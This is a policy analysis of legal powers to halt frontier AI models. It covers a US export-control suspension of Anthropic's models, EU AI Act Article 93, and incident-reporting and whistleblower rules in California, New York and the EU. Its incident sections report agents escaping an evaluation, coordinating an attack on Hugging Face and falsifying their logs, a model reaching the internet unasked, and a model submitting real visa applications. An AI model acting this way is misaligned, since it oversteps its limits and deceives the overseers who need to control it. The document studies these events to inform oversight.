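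The law firm considers the order novel in several respects. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, which the letter did not identify. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable 5's customers sent requests to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but never received the weights. The military-intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner.

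The Harvard Law Review's blog raises a similar doubt about access. Each answer from a model might count as a release of technology to the person who reads it, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

The government also has a reasonable case. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. Lawfare called the legal framework at least "facially plausible." But Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, and the bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that authority.

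Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the legal and technical basis of the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would lead the department to rescind the order.

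### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada that builds technology for lawsuits, had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement.

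Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether the order was legal. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning."

Whether remote access counts as an export remains an open question, and the answer matters for a halt. If a court later ruled that it does not, the department could no longer use export controls to cut off foreign users' access to a chatbot, though it might still control the export of the weights. Even a successful lawsuit could come too late to help the customer. Congress excluded most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review of agency action, which leaves challengers with narrower claims, such as that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

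### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's power is much more clearly designed for AI models. Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate," request three kinds of measure from the provider of a general-purpose model:

- steps to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation and appointing an EU representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU
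- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

Read literally, the evaluation requirement applies only to the second kind of measure, so the Commission could request a withdrawal without testing the model first if it could show that the withdrawal was necessary and appropriate. In practice, it would want strong evidence of a serious risk, because the company could challenge the measure in court as disproportionate.

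Although Article 93 uses the word "request," a provider that refuses risks a heavy fine. Christoph describes this power as the last step in an escalating sequence. Officials can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, and only then request measures.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the weights, the servers that run the model and everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can appoint outside experts after a public call or, more quickly, from its scientific panel.

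Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Companies also have the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, according to a recital in Springlex's copy of the Act. Those rules give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. A withdrawal under this process would probably take several weeks, and longer if the Commission evaluated the model first.

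The implementing regulation contains a faster procedure, in force since August 10. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show that the provider has broken the Act. But a company might challenge the interim power, because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions on evaluations and fines rather than Article 93.

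The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 yet. The power has been in force for only four months, and in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it will start with informal technical dialogues with companies and may use its formal powers when those are not enough. That approach is sensible for missing paperwork, but there might be no time for a dialogue about a dangerous model.

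### Whether Article 93 can stop training

Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market, so they do not fit a model that the developer is still training and has not offered to anyone. The Commission could use its interim power slightly earlier, to block a finished model before its release, but the developer would still have the weights.

Measures to reduce a risk are more promising. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run," and the Act requires providers to manage systemic risks throughout that life. If an evaluation found that a half-trained model was trying to escape, the Commission could argue that pausing the run was a necessary measure.

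The developer could respond by invoking the Act's research exemption, especially if it never planned to sell the model in the EU. A binding commitment to pause would avoid some of this dispute, because the company would have offered it, and the Commission could then enforce it. But the Commission could not rely on a company volunteering to stop its most valuable project.

### No equivalent in California or New York

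California's SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty after a violation, and the Office of Emergency Services can receive reports but cannot order anyone to act on them. New York's amended RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53, also appears to give no one the power to order a halt.

California's attorney general might be able to seek an injunction under the state's general law against unlawful business practices. But the developer would have to be breaking the law, for instance by ignoring its own safety framework, and a judge would have to agree to stop the model.

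### Speed and reach compared

| Question | BIS letter of June 2026 | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Effective on receipt, models offline within hours | Probably weeks, with a faster route in urgent cases |
| Grounds | National security and possible use by foreign military intelligence | Breach of the Act's basic duties or systemic risk; withdrawal if "necessary and appropriate" |
| Public release | Access by foreigners | Availability on the EU market |
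| Internal use | Foreign employees only | Disputed |
| Training | No ban | Possibly, as a measure to reduce a risk |
| Stored weights | No export without a license, but no duty to delete or lock them | No express power to order deletion |
| Court review | Narrow, and no ruling in Legion's case | EU courts can annul the decision |
| Reversal | The Commerce Department can lift or reimpose the requirement by letter | The Commission can end the measure |

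The June case shows that officials can use existing law to take a frontier model offline within hours. Until then, it was reasonable to doubt that they could do this without a new statute, or that they would move so quickly against one of the country's leading AI companies. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and had filed confidentially to go public, but it complied the same evening.

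The complete shutdown, however, was a side effect. Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners' access, and American customers lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey an identical letter and keep its model running for millions of Americans.

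The order also did not prohibit Anthropic's American employees from using Fable 5 internally or training a more capable successor. The company developed its new classifier for the model's safeguards during the shutdown. The restriction on foreign employees could have slowed other projects, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, but it lasted only two weeks.

Suppose the half-trained model in the earlier example got onto the internet on April 10, and its developer was in San Francisco. The Commerce Department could send a letter that afternoon barring the company's foreign staff from the model, but the remaining engineers could legally finish the run on May 31. The European Commission could prepare to keep the model off the EU market, but it would have a much weaker claim to stop a training run in the United States. A halt would require suspending the run that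 day, and neither authority could be confident of doing so.

Both powers also depend on the company obeying. Commerce officials did not switch off any servers themselves in June. The developer could have kept the model running and risked the penalties, and if the weights had been published, no one could have withdrawn the copies. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, large clusters of chips would be in monitored facilities, where inspectors could see whether a run had stopped.

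### A stop order written for a halt

The letter's speed would be worth keeping in a law for a halt, which could let an official order a developer to stop training, running and copying a named model as soon as it receives the order. The law should also bind cloud companies, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their platforms. These companies could cut off access even if the developer refused.

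The law should require the developer to store the weights securely rather than delete them, at least at first. Officials could then reverse a mistaken order, and evaluators could study what had gone wrong. But a model that a company can restore in a day is also easy to restore under political pressure. Releasing it again should therefore require a new evaluation, not only a letter from the official who stopped it.

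Customers also need some protection. Security teams that had used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost it without warning, and the June 26 exemptions restored access only for approved organizations. A similar exemption could work for a model whose main danger is misuse, but it would make no sense for one that might act against even trustworthy users.

The grounds for an order are the hardest part to write. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." But it warns that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new frontier releases, because no developer can yet make a model immune to such jailbreaks.

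Some advocates of a halt might welcome that result, but a narrow jailbreak is poor evidence that a model is close to superintelligence. Better grounds for an order would be a model's attempt to escape, a successful test of automated AI research, or a training run above the legal ceiling. An official could act on early evidence of any of these, and the order could lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it. A fixed hearing date would also give a company or its customers the ruling that Legion never got.

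## Incident reporting as early warning

Officials cannot stop a dangerous model they do not know about. When the half-trained model in the earlier example gets onto the internet on April 10, an authority can suspend the run that day only if the developer notices the escape and reports it within hours. An early-warning rule for a halt would therefore have to cover near misses as well as injuries, and models in training or testing as well as finished ones. The reports would have to go to a body that can act on them.

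California, New York and the EU have rules on reporting AI incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of them, and California officials concluded that the state's rule did not apply.

### What California counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers:

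- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

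Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied the weights of the country's most capable model and nobody was hurt, this law would not require the developer to report it. The clause on catastrophic risk has the highest threshold, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident. A model that had escaped and was about to injure someone for the first time would not trigger it unless the model had also deceived its developer.

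The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Frontier developers of any size must report, but the law penalizes only those above its revenue threshold for failing to do so. A well-funded laboratory without products would therefore not risk that fine.

The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. The summary could help legislators spot trends, but it would be far too slow to serve as a warning. Because so few companies train models of this size, officials may also have to leave out most of the detail to keep it anonymous.

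The law may also fail to cover escapes by models still in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose the example run were ten times larger, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. By April 10 it would have used only about 5 × 10^25, and it would not pass the threshold until around May 16. Under a literal reading, the escaped model would not yet be a frontier model, so the developer would not have to report the escape even if someone had been injured. A court might reject this reading, because the law covers the developer from the start of the run.

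### New York's deadline and the EU's definition

New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed also defined an incident much more broadly than California does. It included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The later amendment, which aligned the act with SB 53, appears to have replaced this definition with California's. If so, New York kept the shorter deadline but lost most of the early warning the broader definition would have provided.

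In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is wider than California's list, because a privacy violation might qualify without any injury. But it still describes harm that has already happened, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

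The Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines for its signatories: two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category is the most useful for a halt, because it includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. But the Code is voluntary and cannot expand the Act's definition, so a company could argue that it has no legal duty to report an escape that caused no harm.

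### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, according to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

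Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test some days later, according to KQED. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the definition clearly did not apply. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but this counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The clause on model weights has the same requirement, so it did not apply either. The event resembled two of the law's catastrophic risks, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading control, but no known damage came close to the required scale.

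The clause on deception is less clear. Its exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment, attack another company or falsify their logs. California's attorney general could therefore argue that the false logs were a deceptive technique to get around monitoring, and that hundreds of agents breaking into a company demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

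OpenAI could reply that such a limited attack did not demonstrate this. But Snow's answer looks less certain now than it did at the hearing, because METR published its findings later in August. The rule is awkward here because officials deciding whether an event is reportable need details they would normally learn from the report.

Excluding some evaluations makes sense, because a state office would learn little from reports of models doing what testers asked. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, which it did. But Mythos then worked out a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not requested. An early-warning rule should cover such actions, even if they begin during a test.

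### What the EU received

OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office by early September. Legal commentators disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the event reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. KQED reported at the time that it was unclear whether the models had taken customer data, which could affect whether the event breached fundamental rights. The Act also sets no number of days for reporting, so the meaning of "undue delay" is open to argument.

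OpenAI did not report every incident involving its agents. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about an incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent security researchers who revealed the incident said the agents had looked for a flaw to exploit. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' use of the site as harmless. The company also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

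Those smaller incidents would have been warnings, since both happened in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed and reported them promptly, officials would have had several weeks before the break-in to ask how it was containing its agents.

The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act reaches in the AI Office's investigation of the two companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Even a clear reporting duty would leave a gap, because the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out.

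OpenAI allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only an 18-day period. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An authority deciding whether to stop a training run would need to know both.

### A definition based on control

In October three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance that defines incidents very differently. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's term "super intelligence control incident." An agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the controls its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

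The guidance separately defines a near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an attacker manipulates a model into misbehaving, the guidance doesn't treat the manipulation as the primary cause of a control incident.

The Hugging Face break-in would easily meet this definition. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October probably would too. One of the company's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. None were processed and nobody was hurt, but the model had crossed a boundary its developer had set.

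| Rule | Main test | Deadline | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk | Not reportable, according to the state, though the deception clause is arguable |
| New York, from 2027 | Apparently the same as California's | 72 hours | Probably the same result |
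| EU | Serious harm, with a category for cybersecurity breaches in the Code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Reported, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to be |
| Federal guidance | Loss of the operator's control, or a near miss | Voluntary | Included |

SB 53 offers a way to use federal standards without a new statute. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but it breaks state law if it doesn't meet the document's standards. It is doubtful whether voluntary guidance would qualify, and a company would have little reason to choose a broader reporting duty.

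The White House said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its AI task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. That process could become useful, but without a legal duty to disclose, it depends on companies' cooperation.

### When the clock starts

A short reporting deadline does not help much if the developer notices the incident late. Anthropic disclosed another case in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company discovered it in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the false tip had qualified as an incident, the two months before Anthropic found it would not have counted toward the deadline.

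If the developer in the example took as long to notice as OpenAI did, nearly two weeks, it would discover the April 10 escape around April 24. If the event had to be reported in all three jurisdictions and New York's 72 hours also began at discovery, New York would get a report by April 27, the AI Office by April 29 and California by May 9. By then, more than two-thirds of the training run would be over. A halt would therefore require developers to monitor their models closely as well as report what they find.

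### OpenAI's proposals for SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

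The proposal would close the gap for half-trained models, but it defines serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications or a model that deceived its developer while staying inside the company's own network. If the goal is a halt, that kind of deception might be the most important incident to report.

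Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. Others were suspicious. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that the extra staff and monitoring technology would burden smaller developers and could create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI, though he also thinks the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI made a similar argument about small companies in 2025, while lobbying against state rules.

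The objection applies more to monitoring than to reporting. Watching thousands of agents throughout a training run takes staff and computing power, whereas California's incident form requires four pieces of information, a small burden for a company that can afford 10^26 operations of training. Legislators could require reports from every frontier developer immediately and phase in the more expensive monitoring duties by company size, although an exemption that lasted too long would leave out well-funded newcomers.

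California has not yet amended the definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). At an oversight hearing on October 27, lawmakers promised a comprehensive package of bills (Leathley (2026), *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

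The agencies' recommendations followed in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The combination matters because the office that now receives California's reports cannot order anyone to stop.

By December 1, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority."

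### Employees as a second source

Employees may see a danger that their company has missed or would rather not report. SB 53 protects some of them if they report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

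The whistleblower rules do not require anyone to have been hurt. A safety researcher who found AI agents falsifying their logs in a test could have grounds to warn the attorney general, even if the company had no duty to report it. In this respect, these rules are better suited to early warning than the incident rules.

The protections are fairly strong for the people they cover. A company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report that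 accuses them.

These rights belong only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who keeps the training cluster running might be the first to notice a model reaching the internet, but might not count as responsible for such risks. The law refers to employees, so it probably also excludes contractors who test models.

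Those workers can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves for reporting violations. But if a developer has no duty to report a harmless escape, it may not have broken any law by keeping quiet, so the workers may have no violation to report. The narrow definition of an incident therefore weakens warnings from these workers as well as from developers. A legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who works on or tests a frontier model, including contractors.

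The attorney general can investigate a tip and sue, but cannot suspend the model. In the EU, the AI Office's whistleblower tool sends tips straight to the regulator, so a warning there is more likely to reach someone who can act on it.

### How much harm should come first

The best argument for requiring companies to report only incidents that cause harm is that officials could otherwise get more reports than they can handle. AI agents often do things nobody asked them to do, and in the Hugging Face case alone, 700 of them joined the attack. If every uninstructed action needed its own report, one bad test could produce hundreds. California's emergency office also handles earthquakes and wildfires. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

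Broad reporting duties can also make reports less candid. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. If companies have to report every near miss, they may have lawyers write the reports. GovAI suggests testing safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. Officials might agree, for example, not to use certain information to punish the company. That seems reasonable for near misses, as long as it doesn't protect a company that keeps ignoring them.

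But harm is a poor test of which reports matter. If a warehouse robot running a frontier model escaped its operator's control and broke a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it in California. A break-in coordinated by hundreds of agents is far better evidence of whether people can control advanced AI, yet the state did not require a report. Advocates of a halt fear an event that leaves no second chance, and a report written after the first injury might come too late to prevent it.

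The harm conditions also undermine SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If no reports arrive, officials cannot tell whether a company's models are safe or the company has missed incidents or kept quiet about them. If near misses were reportable, officials would at least have reason to question a developer that reported none while its competitors reported dozens.

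Developers can't report every incident, because a company that publishes a model's weights may never learn what others do with them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the state office that receives the reports only has to review those from developers.

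Legislators could prevent most of the flood of reports by sorting incidents by urgency instead of injury. Developers would have 24 hours to report a few clear events: a model reaching an outside network without permission, interfering with its own logs, or copying its weights elsewhere. An engineer can check for these events without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Developers could report lesser near misses in a regular list, perhaps with the summaries of internal risks that California's large developers already send every three months. Under this rule, if the developer in the example noticed the April 10 escape at once, its report would be due on April 11, seven weeks before training ended.

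## How durable the rules have proved in 2025 and 2026

A 24-hour reporting duty gives no warning if a new government has repealed it. ControlAI wants the controls in *A Narrow Path* to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, but the chip export controls, the oldest of the rules now in force, are little more than four years old. A durable rule survives a change of government, pressure from the industry it binds, and a challenge in court. Opponents can also defeat a rule without repealing it, by getting legislators to weaken it before it takes effect or by persuading officials not to enforce it.

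### What ended with Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, lasted 448 days. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The order required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. BIS began with a mandatory survey of the leading developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if their plans for the next six months included a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit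 precision.

BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws
- anything else that bore on the model's safety or on national security

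The red-team results would have covered a model's ability to help make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities and copy itself. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year doing so.

The timing of the notices would have suited a halt well. If the tenfold larger version of the example run, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, had started on March 1, BIS could have learned of it four and a half months earlier, because a notice due on October 15 had to list everything planned until April 15. Under the EU's rule, the notice might arrive only two weeks before the run. Reports under the order would also have included the location and total computing power of each large cluster, which neither the EU's notifications nor New York's register will contain.

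It was still only a notification, and BIS wanted the information partly to decide whether the government should stimulate development of such models for defense.

Trump's revocation ended less than it might seem, because the Biden administration had never made the reporting rule final. Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains that a general freeze on new regulations then stopped it. The freeze also covered a proposal to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their chips. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* adds that the requirement for companies to submit safety test results lapsed the same day. The government still had the answers to one survey but could no longer expect regular reports.

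A final rule might not have lasted either. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial readiness for war, and some Republicans in Congress considered this a misuse of the law. The AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers, and it is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Trump signed the June 2026 order on voluntary testing about 16 months after the revocation. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order.

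### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the version that will take effect in January. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A later amendment remodeled the act on California's SB 53, which has no such prohibition, and the amended act appears to have none either.

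This was the most important loss for anyone who wants a halt. The bar would have let New York's attorney general sue over the risk itself, even if a company had fully followed its own safety framework. It applied to deployment rather than training, and a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. But it was closer to a substantive safety standard for frontier models than anything another American state had enacted.

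The maximum penalties also fell by 90%. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The broader definition of a safety incident and the clause on distilled models also appear to have been dropped. In return, the state gained the new office in its Department of Financial Services and the register of developers and their owners.

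Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 even though Trump had just ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Technology companies had lobbied against a stricter version, and the industry found the terms she signed much easier to accept.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In Europe, the pressure led to delays. The EU AI Act puts its longest list of duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a medical device. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

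The duties for systemic-risk models stayed in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, as planned. This was partly because developers of these models had been able to follow the Code of Practice for a year, whereas the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The number of companies affected probably mattered too. High-risk duties would apply to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, but only a few developers, most of them American, train models above 10^25 FLOP.

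But the Commission could still weaken the systemic-risk duties without a new law by raising the compute threshold, as France and Germany want. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, every duty would remain in the Act, but the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to 31 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

### Pre-emption by executive order and lawsuit

Congress can pass a statute that overrides conflicting state laws, which is called pre-emption, but it twice failed to do so for AI in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). That attempt also failed.

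Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so he told federal agencies to pressure the states in other ways. The Justice Department had to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain how existing federal law might override state rules.

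*Executive Order 14365* (2025) also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of objectionable state laws. The list must include laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A First Amendment challenge would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than most laws, because nearly all of their duties are to publish or report something.

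The agencies moved slowly. Of those with a March 11 deadline, only the Justice Department met it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). It set up its task force on January 9 to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with federal law. The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a draft statement, which treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

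Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before any judge had ruled on it. The act concerned discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over it. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC says it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, since Polis had wanted to revise the act from the start. But a state that expects years of litigation has a reason to compromise even if it would have won.

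The White House has also lobbied state politicians directly. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah. One Republican legislator's transparency bill applied only to developers that used at least 10^26 operations and capped penalties at $1 million, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the White House treated it as an existential threat. A state that tried to license training runs could expect far more resistance.

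No court appears to have decided whether any state law on frontier models is valid. A ruling against SB 53 could affect New York and Illinois as well, because their laws copy so much of it.

### Pre-emption by Congress

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the closest thing yet to a federal law on frontier models, a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main duties for developers cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

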